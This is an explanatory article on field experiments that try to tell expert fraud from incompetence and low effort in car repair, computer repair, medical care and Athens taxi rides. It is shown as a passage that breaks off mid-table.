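# Field experiments that separate expert incompetence from overcharging in repair and medical markets

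## Why a bad repair or prescription does not reveal its cause

A credence good is a service whose buyers cannot tell what they need, and often cannot tell afterwards whether the seller did the right thing. Common examples are car repair, computer repair, medical care and legal advice. The seller, whom economists call the expert, both finds the problem and sells the solution, so the buyer must trust the expert on both. Some experts abuse that trust, some lack the skill to find the fault, and some do not bother to look for it. Economists and health researchers have tried to tell these causes of bad service apart by sending undercover customers with known problems to garages, computer shops and clinics, and by comparing what clinicians know with what they do.

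Suppose a car sometimes will not start because a battery cable has worked loose. A mechanic could tighten it in a minute or two, but the garage instead replaces the starter motor, the electric motor that turns the engine over. This job normally involves disconnecting the battery and reconnecting it afterwards, so the mechanic tightens the loose cable along the way. The driver pays for the new motor and the labour and, because the car now starts, has good reason to think the old motor was broken.

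Three different mechanics could have written that bill. One saw the loose cable and kept quiet because replacing a starter motor pays better than tightening a cable. Another heard the car click without starting and thought the starter motor was dead, not knowing that a weak electrical supply produces the same symptom. A third knew how to check the cable but skipped it because four more cars were waiting. The innocent explanations are at least plausible to people in the trade. Truckspares365's *How to reduce warranty costs on starter motors* (2013), a parts supplier's advice to garages, describes a faulty starter motor as the most common misdiagnosis for a car that only clicks, when the cause may be the battery, a corroded cable or a poor earth connection. The supplier has an interest in fewer returned parts and gives no count, so its claim is an illustration rather than a measurement of how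 often this happens.

Inspecting the old part does not reveal the cause either. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), which gave the economics of credence goods its standard model, begins with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. A driver who does so learns that the garage changed the starter motor. If he has the old motor tested, he may learn that it was sound, but not whether the mechanic knew that when he replaced it.

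### Outcomes and causes

Economists sort bad service by what the customer needed, received and paid for. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates the categories with a leaking car radiator.

- Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the customer's problem. The mechanic changes only a gasket, and the radiator leaks again a few days later.
- Overtreatment is doing more than the problem needs, whatever the reason. The mechanic replaces the whole radiator when a gasket would have stopped the leak.
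- Overcharging is billing for more work or parts than the seller supplied. The customer gets a gasket and pays for a radiator.

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from buyer to seller, but it does further harm if customers put off repairs they need for fear of being overcharged.

Customers notice undertreatment more easily than overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish four cases, in which a customer has a minor or a major problem and gets a cheap or an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment fixes both problems, while the cheap one fixes only the minor one. In three of the four cases, the treatment works and the customer is satisfied. Only the customer who had the major problem and got the cheap treatment finds out what he needed and what he got. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how often experts overtreat, since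 a customer whose starter motor was replaced needlessly still has a working car and no reason to complain.

How a dishonest seller cheats depends on what the customer can check. Suppose the customer pays only if the car works but cannot see the repair. A cheating garage then does the small job and bills for the large one, because fitting the unneeded part would cost it money and earn it nothing extra. If the customer inspects the parts, the garage has to fit the unneeded part to charge for it. Needless work is therefore odd behaviour for a cheat when nobody checks the parts. The tests below use similar reasoning about costs.

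Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging are outcomes, as distinct from causes such as fraud, incompetence and low effort. Fraud means the expert knowingly gives, recommends or bills for the wrong service for gain. Incompetence means the expert fails because they lack the knowledge or skill to find or fix the problem. Low effort means the expert fails because they did not look, ask or test, although they knew how.

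Much of the literature does not separate incompetence from fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and the researchers classed any recommendation to treat as unnecessary "and hence as fraudulent". This would put a dentist who misread a shadow on an X-ray in the same category as one who invented a cavity.

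Overcharging comes closest to fraud, since a seller generally knows which parts he fitted, but researchers' measures of it can also count honest failures. In *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, Rasch and Waibel (2015) use garage tests by the German Automobile Association, which recorded overcharging when a garage charged for more repairs than it had fixed faults. A mechanic who billed in good faith for a repair that did not work could therefore be counted as overcharging. Rasch and Waibel include the garage's competence as a separate variable, but they examine whether it alters the incentive to overcharge, not whether a particular wrong bill was a mistake.

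### The assumption of perfect diagnosis

The habit of reading errors as fraud comes partly from theory. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expert posts a price for each treatment and the customer decides whether to visit. The expert then diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment, provides one and sends the bill. The model assumes that her diagnosis is always correct and that a sufficient treatment always works, so any wrong treatment must be deliberate.

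This simplification works well for isolating incentives. Write $c_L$ and $c_H$ for the costs of the cheap and the expensive treatment, and $p_L$ and $p_H$ for their prices. Suppose the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided. If the margin on the expensive treatment, $p_H - c_H$, is larger than the margin on the cheap one, $p_L - c_L$, the expert gives everyone the expensive treatment. If it is smaller, she gives everyone the cheap one. If the margins are equal, she gains nothing by lying and is assumed to treat honestly. Customers can work out these incentives from the posted prices, so experts do best by posting prices with equal margins.

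Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove from this that the market removes fraud at no cost under three conditions. Customers must have the same risk of a major problem and place the same value on a solution. They must be committed to treatment once the expert has made a recommendation. And either they can verify the treatment, or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. An economist who accepts the model and then sees bad repairs will look for the condition that failed, rather than consider that the expert simply made a mistake.

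In a footnote, the two economists acknowledge that experts may differ in ability and may hide how much effort they put into a diagnosis. They leave both problems aside because they are less specific to credence goods, not because they are less important. Most later work made the same simplification. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that most of the literature assumes an accurate diagnosis, and that the large majority of studies also assume a costless one.

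Including the cost of diagnosis complicates the result about prices. In a 2009 model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, which the 2020 review summarises, the expert can examine the customer at a cost that the customer cannot observe, or skip the examination and sell everyone either the cheap treatment or the expensive one. Equal margins on the two treatments remove her incentive to lie about a diagnosis, but also her incentive to make one. An expert who sells everyone the expensive treatment without an examination is hard to classify. She does not know that it is unnecessary in any given case, so her failure is low effort. But if she skips the examination because the sale is profitable without it, and lets the customer believe that she made one, she is close to fraud.

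Diagnostic ability matters as well as effort. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025), in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*, keep the standard model but let experts differ in ability. A high-ability expert always diagnoses correctly. A low-ability expert is right with probability $q$, where $1/2 \le q < 1$, and otherwise mistakes a minor problem for a major one or the reverse. Customers cannot tell which type they face. Overtreatment and undertreatment can then come from an expert who honestly follows a wrong diagnosis, and for an expert with weak diagnostic skill it can even be efficient to give every customer the same treatment. Better diagnostic skill makes no difference if both types give everyone the expensive treatment.

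An honest expert might be right to ignore his own diagnosis, as an invented example shows. Suppose a working car is worth 1,000 euros to its owner, the cheap repair costs 50 euros and the expensive one 300, half of all cars need the expensive one, and the mechanic's diagnosis is right 70 per cent of the time. When he thinks the cheap repair will do, there is still a 30 per cent chance that it will not. If the customer gets no second attempt, as in the model, following that diagnosis saves 250 euros but carries an expected loss of 300, so the mechanic should fit the expensive part in every car. Half of his customers then get more than they needed, and a researcher who checked the cars would find widespread overtreatment even though the mechanic had not lied.

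A second opinion is also an imperfect way to detect cheating, because two honest mechanics can disagree. Baumann and Rasch (2023), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, point out that an inappropriate recommendation may stem from an uncertain or inaccurate diagnosis.

### Disguised customers and open tests

Researchers who want to know the cause first need a case in which they know the right answer. An audit study provides one by sending disguised customers with a known problem to real sellers who do not know they are being studied. Billing records and insurance data can show that experts do more of whatever pays more, but Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, observe that studies using such data generally lack controlled variation. An experimenter can send the same problem to many sellers and change one thing, such as how well informed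 the customer seems. However, an audit records what the seller did and charged, not what he noticed and believed.

For machines, researchers usually plant a fault in a car or computer so that they know the correct repair in advance. The Automobile Protection Association, for example, used a loose battery cable in an undercover test for CTV News' *Garages fail battery test*. If almost any trained mechanic could find the fault, ignorance is a weak explanation for a wrong repair, but honest mechanics will also miss a difficult fault. The rest of the machine has to be sound too, because a worn part that the researchers overlooked would make a good recommendation look unnecessary.

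In medicine, researchers use a standardized patient, a person trained to present the same illness in the same words to many clinicians. If two doctors prescribe differently, it cannot be because one had a sicker or more talkative patient. The method suits complaints that a healthy person can describe convincingly, such as chest pain or the diarrhoea of a child who is at home. It works badly for illnesses with visible signs, such as a rash or swelling, and researchers have to plan for blood tests and injections that the actor should not undergo.

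In a vignette, the researcher openly describes a case to a clinician, who says what he or she would ask, test and prescribe. No fee depends on the answer and no other patients are waiting, so the answer is closer to what the clinician knows than to what he or she usually does. It is still an imperfect measure of knowledge, because naming an examination is easier than carrying one out, and a clinician who finds the exercise tedious may give short answers. If researchers also send disguised patients with the same illness, they can calculate the know-do gap, which is the share of cases handled correctly in vignettes minus the share handled correctly with disguised patients.

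### Patterns that point to a cause

None of these designs shows a motive directly, so researchers look for error patterns that one cause is more likely to produce than another.

| Pattern in the errors | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They cost the seller money | Incompetence or low effort | Which of the two; whether the seller saved time worth more than the lost sale, or gave up a sale to win later business |
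| They rise with the seller's gain | Fraud | Whether profit changed what the seller said, or only how hard he looked |
| They persist in an open test of knowledge | Incompetence | Whether the expert would do the right thing if he knew it; whether he tried in the test |
| They vanish when someone watches the expert | Low effort or fraud | Which of the two; whether the observer also reminded or taught the expert |

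A garage that looks at the car with the loose cable, finds nothing and charges nothing shows the first pattern, because a cheat would have sold the driver something. But the garage's costs include the mechanic's time. On a busy day, it may earn more by glancing at the car and sending it away than by searching properly for an hour, in which case the error did not cost it anything.

The most direct evidence of fraud is a link between errors and profit, but this link can also arise without deliberate deception. A mechanic who stops searching as soon as he finds something he can bill for will make more errors where parts are expensive, yet he may believe what he tells the customer. Bills can offer a finer test than repairs. Honest mistakes should sometimes leave an item off the bill, so carelessness is a poor explanation when nearly all of a shop's billing mistakes favour the shop.

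A doctor who would prescribe a needless antibiotic in a vignette, an open test in which the prescription earns him nothing, probably believes it is the right treatment. But he may have formed that belief in a practice that made money from antibiotics, so his incompetence today does not show that profit never played a part. A doctor who does not know the right treatment may also be skipping questions he knows he should ask, so ignorance does not rule out other causes.

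If an expert stops making an error when watched, the expert already had the skill to avoid it, because being watched doesn't teach a skill. But interventions seldom consist of watching alone. Jackson and Schneider (2015), in *Checklists and Worker Behavior*, study an auto-repair firm that gave its mechanics checklists and monitored whether they used them. Monitoring affects effort, while a checklist also helps a willing mechanic who forgets a step. Because the firm introduced both together, a change in the mechanics' work does not by itself show which one caused it.

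The patterns are more informative in combination. Suppose a mechanic finds the loose cable whenever the foreman stands beside him but often misses it when he works alone. He has the skill, so the remaining explanations are low effort and fraud. If he misses it just as often on days when the garage has no starter motor to sell, low effort is the better explanation. If he misses it mainly when he earns a commission on the starter motor, fraud becomes much more likely, though he may have stopped looking once he had something to sell.

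## Covert garage visits with a planted fault

Henry Schneider, an economist then doing his doctorate at Yale, took a used Subaru to 40 garages. Before each visit he loosened the battery cable and drained some of the coolant. He told every garage the same memorised story, that he had recently bought the car without having it checked and that it had failed to start a few times. He asked the mechanics to look into the starting problem and to inspect the car thoroughly.

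The loose cable tested whether a garage could diagnose the problem the customer described, since a car that sometimes will not start should lead a mechanic to the battery and its cables. The coolant fault tested whether the garage did the inspection, because nothing in the customer's story hinted at it and a mechanic would notice it only by inspecting the car.

Mechanics at 27 of the 40 garages told Schneider about the cable, and 11 garages mentioned the coolant. Ten recommended costly repairs that the car clearly did not need, such as a new starter motor or battery. These counts come from a 2007 column by the journalist David Leonhardt, excerpted in Naked Capitalism's *Quelle Surprise! Experts Give Self-Serving Diagnoses* (2007) and Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012). According to another extract, in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Problem LXVII in the Marketization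 of Health Care*, only about 20 per cent of the garages, or eight, deserved a passing grade. Schneider published the full study later, in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012), so its counts may differ a little. He concluded that undertreatment and overtreatment were both widespread.

An older figure seems inconsistent with these counts. In 2006, Marginal Revolution's *Adverse selection is overrated* reported from an early draft that mechanics neglected urgent problems 77 per cent of the time. That matches neither fault alone, since 13 garages (32.5 per cent) did not report the cable and 29 (72.5 per cent) did not report the coolant. The post does not define an urgent problem, but the figure may be the share of garages that failed to report one or both faults. That share must be between 72.5 and 100 per cent, and 31 garages would make it 77.5. Nine garages would then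 have reported both faults, close to the eight or so that passed. This is a guess, since the draft may have covered fewer visits or counted other faults.

### How many garages could have been cheating

Twenty-nine garages did not mention the low coolant. Greed explains this poorly, because a dishonest garage could have sold a top-up and a search for the leak, or blamed the radiator and sold a new one, and the owner could have seen for himself that the level was low. Lack of skill is not a much better explanation, because on most cars anyone can read the coolant level from the marks on a plastic tank. Most of these mechanics probably did not look, although a few may have topped up the coolant without mentioning it.

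A mechanic who recommended an unneeded starter motor or battery could have been committing fraud or honestly misdiagnosing the fault, but the counts still limit how many of the ten recommendations were fraudulent.

The lower limit on dishonest recommendations is zero, because thirteen garages missed the cable and all ten needless recommendations could have come from mechanics among them who made an honest mistake. The upper limit is ten, or 25 per cent of the garages. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around that share runs from about 14 to 40 per cent, so the upper limit for garages in general could be higher than a quarter.

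To narrow the range, one would need to know how many garages found the cable and still recommended a needless repair. Call this number $K$. Separate totals of 27 and 10 among 40 garages only imply

$$\max(0,\ 27 + 10 - 40) \le K \le 10,$$

so $K$ could be anything from zero to ten. A high value would be strong evidence of fraud, since a mechanic who has found a loose cable has little reason to blame the starter motor. Even then, $K$ would not be a strict lower limit on fraud. A mechanic can tighten a cable and honestly suspect that the battery is failing too.

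If eight garages passed, 32 failed, and at most ten of those recommended a costly, needless repair. At least 22 of the 32, or about two-thirds, therefore failed without recommending one. Error or low effort explains these failures better than a plan to sell unnecessary parts.

However, a garage could also cheat without selling unnecessary parts. Schneider had asked for a thorough inspection, and a garage that charged for one knowing that nobody had done it also committed fraud. If every failing garage did this, the upper limit would rise from ten garages to 32. Whether the missed coolant counts as low effort or fraud therefore depends partly on whether the garage charged for a thorough inspection, and on whether the person who wrote the bill knew what the mechanic had skipped.

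Recorded overcharging was much rarer. According to Rasch and Waibel, Schneider found it in three of 51 visits, averaging 32 dollars each, and it made up two per cent of all charges. They note that he pooled data from two studies, which would explain why the number of visits is not 40. This kind of count works well for detecting charges for parts that were never supplied and repairs that were never done, but it can easily miss a hasty inspection.

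Rasch and Waibel mention another of his results, that garages with more free capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair. An idle garage has more reason to invent work, but it also has more time to find real faults. If idle garages were inventing work, their extra recommendations should be for starter motors and batteries, whereas closer inspection should lead to more recommendations for the cable and the coolant.

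### Customers who might come back

Schneider also tested whether the prospect of future business improves the service. The undercover customer posed as a one-time customer in some visits and as someone who might return in others, and Schneider compared the visits in matched pairs, one of each kind. According to Naked Capitalism's extract, the theory is that some customers can distinguish good service from bad and will tell their friends and relatives, so a garage's reputation eventually becomes known.

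A garage that cheats or skimps by choice should treat a customer who may return better than a one-time customer, because it could lose future business. A mechanic who cannot find the fault will fail both equally. Schneider found no significant improvement in the treatment of potential repeat customers, as one would expect from incompetence.

But a study of this size could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose the 40 visits were split evenly between the two roles, and eight of the ten needless recommendations went to one-time customers and two to repeat customers. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6.5 per cent of the time. So even though repeat customers received only a quarter as many needless recommendations, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Matching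 the visits in pairs can make a comparison somewhat more sensitive, but it cannot make up for so few cases.

It seems less likely that the garages missed or disbelieved the story about future business, because Rasch and Waibel report that the customer's role affected the diagnosis fee. The prospect of repeat business apparently changed the garages' prices but had no measurable effect on their repairs. Incompetence could explain this, but so could deliberate calculation. Customers can compare fees, but few can judge a diagnosis, so a garage gains little by improving its diagnoses.

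Reputation seems to matter when customers can see the result. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) studied vehicle emission inspections in California, where drivers learn at once whether their car has passed. Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and firms' failure rates affected demand among drivers in general. This is a strong incentive, though it rewards firms for passing cars rather than for testing them accurately. Schneider's customers had no such result to go by, so his finding is little guide to whether garages would improve if customers could recognise good work.

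### The same fault in Canada

The Automobile Protection Association, the Canadian consumer group whose loose-cable test appeared earlier, has used this fault more than once. Auto Service World's *Required Reading* (2003) carries the group's release on a test of 51 garages in Montreal, Toronto, Calgary and Vancouver. The researchers first fitted a 1999 Dodge Caravan with a new battery, starter motor, spark plugs and other parts, so that garages had no good reason to replace them. The bills ranged from nothing to 1,240 dollars. Schneider also measured overcharging in 51 visits, so this may be his second set of data, but Rasch and Waibel do not identify it. In the other test, which CTV News reported, the group took two cars to 19 randomly selected garages.

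The table sorts the garages in all three tests by what they did about the cable and whether they recommended or did needless work. It leaves out the coolant, which only Schneider drained. His entries are ranges because $K$ is unknown.

| Test | Garages | Found the cable, no needless work | Failed on the cable, no needless work | Needless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 40 | 17 to 27 | 3 to 13 | 10 |
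| Auto Service World | 51 | 25 | 11 | 15 |
| CTV News | 19 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

These figures weaken the case for innocent error. In the Canadian tests, needless work accounts for 15 of 26 failures and 9 of 13. In Schneider's test, it accounts for between 43 and 77 per cent of failures on the cable alone. The share was at most 10 of 32 when failures on the drained coolant were also counted, because garages earned nothing by missing that fault. A researcher who plants more faults of that kind will find more failures that look innocent. The ratio of error to fraud therefore depends on the choice of faults, and such tests cannot establish a general one.

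Some of the failures in Canada are clearly not fraud. One Toronto garage found the loose connector but forgot to tighten it, and its mechanic gained nothing by leaving it loose. The four garages in the CTV News test that found nothing and did no needless work also seem to have failed through incompetence or low effort.

CTV News describes the six garages that did needless work. One of them, a Canadian Tire store, charged 507 dollars for a new battery and two spark plugs. When the customer asked for her old plugs, which had done about 1,000 kilometres, the store gave her another car's plugs, which had done about 80,000. The store may have mixed up the plugs by accident, or it may have tried to make the replacement look justified. Kerschbamer and Sutter warn that customers who ask to see the replaced parts may be shown parts from another car.

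A second Canadian Tire store replaced a good battery for 407 dollars. On the inspection form, someone had crossed out the battery's original rating of "satisfactory" and written "unsatisfactory". George Iny of the Automobile Protection Association inferred that someone other than the mechanic had decided to sell a part. If so, the mechanic was competent but the store was dishonest. However, the form would look the same if a second battery test had given a different result. Canadian Tire denied that anyone had told the customer unnecessary work was required.

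Three other garages blamed the battery test. A Kal Tire branch said that the battery had no label, so its mechanic had to guess what reading counted as a pass. If that is true, the researchers' own car made an honest mistake more likely. A Fountain Tire owner blamed human or equipment error, offered a refund and replaced his testing equipment. The owner of a Midas garage said that his technician had trusted a faulty tester and had not checked the terminal. All three gave these explanations after a television programme had caught them, which is a good reason to doubt them. But replacing a tester costs money, and the Fountain Tire owner would have had little reason to do it if he had known that his old one worked.

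The sixth garage, another Kal Tire branch, found and tightened the cable but also replaced the ignition switch, for a total of 355 dollars. In Schneider's data, this visit would count toward $K$. The company said that the core of the switch was loose and that battery problems do not usually cause intermittent starting trouble. So even a garage that found the fault can give an innocent explanation for the extra work, and only an examination of the old switch could show whether that explanation was true.

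The share of fraudulent garages would be 2 in 19 (11 per cent) if the two Canadian Tire cases were fraud and all the others were mistakes, and 9 in 19 (47 per cent) if all nine garages that recommended or did needless work were cheating. The lower figure assumes that the spark plugs and the altered form were deliberate.

Pay may also help explain the results. Former Canadian Tire employees told the association in 2003 that many stores paid counter staff a commission on the customer's bill, and paid mechanics a premium for finishing a job in less time than the customer paid for. Such a system rewards both needless sales and haste, so it could produce both fraud and low effort. The Midas owner said that his company pays no commission on parts. Over three years of the association's tests, Midas failed 38 per cent of the time and Canadian Tire 53 per cent, and Midas charged significantly less.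 The difference is consistent with an effect of pay, but the chains may also differ in staff, training and prices. Midas's failure rate without commission on parts suggests that much of the bad service has some other cause.

### Competence and overcharging in Germany

Rasch and Waibel ask which garages overcharge. They use tests that the German Automobile Association ran in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. The association borrowed members' cars that were due for the main inspection, and its engineers planted the same five faults in each: a dead licence-plate lamp, low pressure in the spare wheel, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a misaligned headlight. Carmakers' inspection guidelines list all five. Only six of the 134 garages in the sample overcharged. These six found an average of 3.0 faults, compared with 4.3 for the others.

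The natural reading is that incompetent garages bill wrongly by mistake, but Rasch and Waibel derive the same pattern from deliberate cheating. In their model, a garage faces a customer with a minor problem. It can recommend the cheap repair at price $p_L$, or claim that the car needs the expensive one at price $p_H$, and in both cases it does only the cheap work, at cost $c_L$. A customer who hears the higher price may go elsewhere. If $a$ is the probability that the customer accepts, honesty pays when

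$$p_L - c_L > a\,(p_H - c_L).$$

A more competent garage works faster, which lowers its cost by some amount $\gamma$. This adds $\gamma$ to the profit from honesty but only $a\gamma$ to the expected profit from cheating, because only a fraction $a$ of customers accept the inflated price and the rest leave. For example, if the honest price is 100 euros, the inflated price is 180, the garage's cost is 60 and 40 per cent of customers accept the inflated price, honesty earns 40 euros per customer and cheating earns 48. If the cost falls to 40 euros, honesty earns 60 and cheating 56. The more competent garage is therefore honest, because it loses more profit when a customer leaves.

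The pattern could also come from how competence and overcharging were measured, because competence is the number of faults found and overcharging depends on the number fixed. A garage that found and fixed all five faults had no planted fault left to bill for falsely, and none of the six garages that overcharged had found all five. A careless garage that ticked every item on the list and billed accordingly would count as both incompetent and fraudulent. Rasch and Waibel acknowledge that they cannot tell intended from unintended overcharging and have to assume that garages know what they are billing for.

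The garages' finances are better evidence of a motive. Three of the six that overcharged had debts larger than their assets, compared with about 12 per cent of the rest. A garage close to bankruptcy has a reason to pad its bills and less reason to worry about its reputation. But it may also be short of staff and make more mistakes. Only six garages overcharged, so one more or one fewer with such debts would change the comparison a good deal.

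A laboratory experiment can remove the uncertainty about what the seller knew. In *Car Mechanics in the Lab*, Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2009) brought real mechanics into experimental markets for credence goods. In the standard version of such a market, the experimenter tells the seller which treatment the customer needs, as the theory assumes perfect diagnosis. Because the seller doesn't have to diagnose anything, this design isolates the willingness to cheat but cannot show how often mechanics in a real garage fail to find the fault.

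The German garages missed about 15 per cent of the planted faults on average, whereas Schneider's 40 garages failed to report 42 of 80, or just over half. Low coolant was among the faults in both studies. The German mechanics were doing a routine inspection from a list that showed where to look, which suggests that many of Schneider's mechanics could have found the coolant problem too. Differences between the countries, the cars and the type of visit could account for part of the gap.

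Schneider later tested lists of this kind more directly, in an experiment with Kirabo Jackson on monitored checklists. Revenue was 20 per cent higher during the experiment. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013), treats the checklists as a way for managers to control moral hazard, the economists' term for slack or self-serving behaviour by people whose work is hard to observe. On that reading, the mechanics had been overlooking work that would have earned the firm money, much as the garages in Schneider's earlier study overlooked the coolant. But revenue alone does not show that the cars needed the extra work, since a checklist also gives a mechanic more things to sell.

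## Easy faults and varied customers in computer repair and taxis

The garages in Schneider's study failed so often that it is hard to tell which failures were deliberate. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics missed at least one planted fault in about 80 per cent of all 91 visits. Economists at the universities of Innsbruck and Cologne instead chose a fault that any competent shop could find and fix within minutes, and varied only what the seller believed about the customer.

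Suppose that some sellers make honest mistakes and others cheat. If the researchers assign two kinds of customer to shops at random, both kinds should meet equally skilled technicians. They also bring in the same fault, so honest mistakes should be equally common in both groups. Write $e$ for the share of visits with an honest mistake, $f_0$ for the share in which the seller cheats an ordinary customer, and $f_1$ for the share in which the seller cheats a customer who looks easier or more profitable to cheat. The rates of bad service in the two groups are then

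$$r_0 = e + f_0, \qquad r_1 = e + f_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_1 - r_0 = f_1 - f_0 \le f_1.$$

The honest mistakes cancel out, so the difference between the groups is a lower bound on how often sellers cheat the more tempting customer. But $r_0$, the bad service that ordinary customers receive, could still be all error, all fraud or any mix of the two.

This reasoning fails if the customer's words change the rate of honest mistakes, for instance by misleading the technician. An easy fault reduces that risk because, if almost nobody gets the job wrong by accident, $e$ is close to zero and cannot differ much between the groups.

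### Insured customers in Austria

In an experiment published in 2016, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took identical refurbished computers to 61 Austrian repair shops, about a quarter of the country's total. They had disabled one of the two memory modules, which hold data while a computer is running, in each machine. The computers would not start and showed an unambiguous error message, but everything else worked. All the customers said they needed a bill, and some added that it was for their insurance.

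Fifty-eight shops repaired the computer. *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), a press release from the University of Cologne, gives the average bill as 70.17 euros without insurance and 128.68 euros with it, an increase of 83 per cent. The other three shops said that the computer was beyond repair, a conclusion that a competent technician who had read the error message would be unlikely to reach. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) reports that this advice was spread evenly across the two groups, so there is no sign that insurance prompted it. These shops may have been incompetent, or they may have hoped to sell a new computer.

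The researchers then had their university's IT department inspect the repaired computers. They compared the inspections with the bills to separate needless repairs from inflated charges. Five shops did needless repairs, all for insured customers, and their bills averaged 200.58 euros. If the 58 repaired computers were split evenly between the groups, chance alone would put all five needless repairs in the same group about 5 per cent of the time. This contrast is suggestive but not convincing by itself.

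The needless repairs also account for only part of the higher bills. Assuming the same even split, the 24 shops that made no needless repairs for an insured customer charged about 114 euros on average, about 44 euros more than uninsured customers paid.

Most of the remaining increase came from labour. Twenty-seven invoices stated the hours worked, which averaged 0.55 without insurance and 1.02 with it. The extra 28 minutes come to 41.11 euros in the press release, or 70 per cent of the difference between the groups, which implies an hourly rate of about 87 euros. This division is approximate, because the 31 shops that did not state their hours may have behaved differently, and some of the extra hours may have gone into needless repairs that the five shops really did.

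Hours are also easier to inflate than parts, because a customer can ask to see the old part but not the time.

### Whether the extra hours were real

The IT department could see what the shops had done to the computers but not how long the technicians had taken, so longer billed hours could mean slower or more thorough work.

Kerschbamer and Sutter think this unlikely. The repair takes 10 to 15 minutes, and most shops bill by the half-hour, so an honest bill should be for half an hour. That is close to the average for uninsured customers. A technician who worked for 31 minutes, for example by also testing the rest of the computer, could honestly bill a full hour, which makes the innocent explanation slightly more plausible. But the average for insured customers was slightly more than an hour. If those bills were honest, either most technicians did a good deal of extra testing or a few spent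 several hours on the job.

A technician might charge an insured customer more in good faith. He might think she would want a full check, since it costs her nothing, or he might spend time on a damage report for the insurer. Kerschbamer and Sutter contrast this with second-degree moral hazard. In ordinary moral hazard, an insured customer takes less care to keep costs down. In the second-degree version, the seller inflates the bill because he expects her to resist less.

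The researchers also asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more, and offered five possible reasons. Most chose the answer that insured customers care less about keeping the cost down because someone else is paying. That answer is consistent with overcharging, but also with a technician testing more thoroughly because the customer would not mind the expense. Overcharging is the most likely explanation for the extra hours as a whole, because honest thoroughness could explain them only if it were both common and unusually expensive, but this does not show that any particular billed hour was false.

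### Taxi rides in Athens

Researchers can measure the service itself in a taxi ride. Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter sent undercover passengers on 348 rides in Athens, each carrying a GPS logger that recorded the route. They calculated the correct fare from the route and the official tariff, then counted any higher charge as overcharging and any detour as overtreatment. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe the experiment in detail.

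The passengers worked in groups of three. They waited out of sight near a taxi stand and took separate taxis to the same destination one after another, so traffic and weather were nearly the same for all three. One passenger posed as a local and gave only the destination, in Greek. Another, also in Greek, asked whether the driver knew the place and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same in English.

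These roles differ in what the passenger seems to know. Neither the Greek visitor nor the foreigner would recognise a detour. But taxi tariffs are the same throughout Greece, so the Greek visitor should know the surcharges and night rate as well as a local does, while the foreigner probably does not. A driver who exploits ignorance should therefore take both visitors on detours but overcharge mainly the foreigner.

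Drivers took both kinds of visitor significantly further than locals, with no significant difference between the two. Detours made up about 5 per cent of an average trip of 13 kilometres. Drivers overcharged foreigners on 23 per cent of rides and Greeks on 6 per cent. Overcharging added about 25 per cent, or 3 euros, to the fare, whereas the detours cost less than 1 euro on average.

Incompetence does not explain this pattern well, because a driver who applies the wrong tariff by accident should do so regardless of the passenger. Greek visitors had no foreign accent, yet their detours were about as long as the foreigners', so misheard destinations are not a good explanation either. A more plausible innocent explanation is that drivers who were unsure of the way could ask locals for directions but not visitors. This could explain some of the detours, but not the false fares.

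If honest mistakes about the fare were equally common for all passengers, they could account for at most 6 of the 23 per cent. At least 17 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the overcharging of foreigners, would then be deliberate. The 6 per cent for Greek passengers could still be all mistakes or all fraud. The figures also don't show exactly why drivers singled out foreigners. Kerschbamer and Sutter attribute it to the foreigners' ignorance of the tariff, but acknowledge that drivers may be more willing to cheat outsiders, which would also be fraud.

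In a second experiment in Athens, with 400 rides, every passenger claimed to be unfamiliar with the city and asked for a receipt. Some added that their employer would reimburse them. These passengers were about 17 per cent more likely than the others to pay too much, but they were not taken on longer detours. This makes sense if drivers considered what passengers would object to, because an employer would cover the inflated fare but the passenger would still lose time on a detour. Carelessness would not explain why drivers overcharged these passengers more often but did not take them on longer detours.

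Most drivers did not overcharge anyone. They charged foreigners the correct fare or less on 77 per cent of rides, even though they kept any extra they took and, in a city with about 14,000 taxi drivers, had little chance of meeting the same passenger again.

### Customers who guess at the fault

Mentioning insurance makes a customer look less careful about money. In a later experiment in Germany, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether customers do better if they first look up the problem online (*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*). They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, as can happen when someone drops a laptop. The laptop then shows a black screen and beeps. A technician can repair it without spare parts by removing a cover and pressing the modules back in.

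A website that explains the beeps lists the memory modules as the most likely cause, followed by the main board, the circuit board that connects the computer's components. A customer who consults it can therefore easily settle on the wrong cause. The researchers emailed each shop one of five scripts and sent someone else to drop off the laptop. That person did not know which script the shop had received, so they could not influence the result by behaving differently.

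Of 119 shops, two said they could not repair the laptop, and the researchers excluded them from the price comparison. Another called it irreparable but saved the data on a new hard drive. The other 116 repaired it.

| What the customer wrote | Shops | Average price (euros) | Shops claiming an unneeded repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or the price | 24 | 38.21 | 3 |
| Suspects the memory modules (correct) | 24 | 44.85 | 1 |
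| Call me if it will cost more than 50 euros | 23 | 47.09 | 1 |
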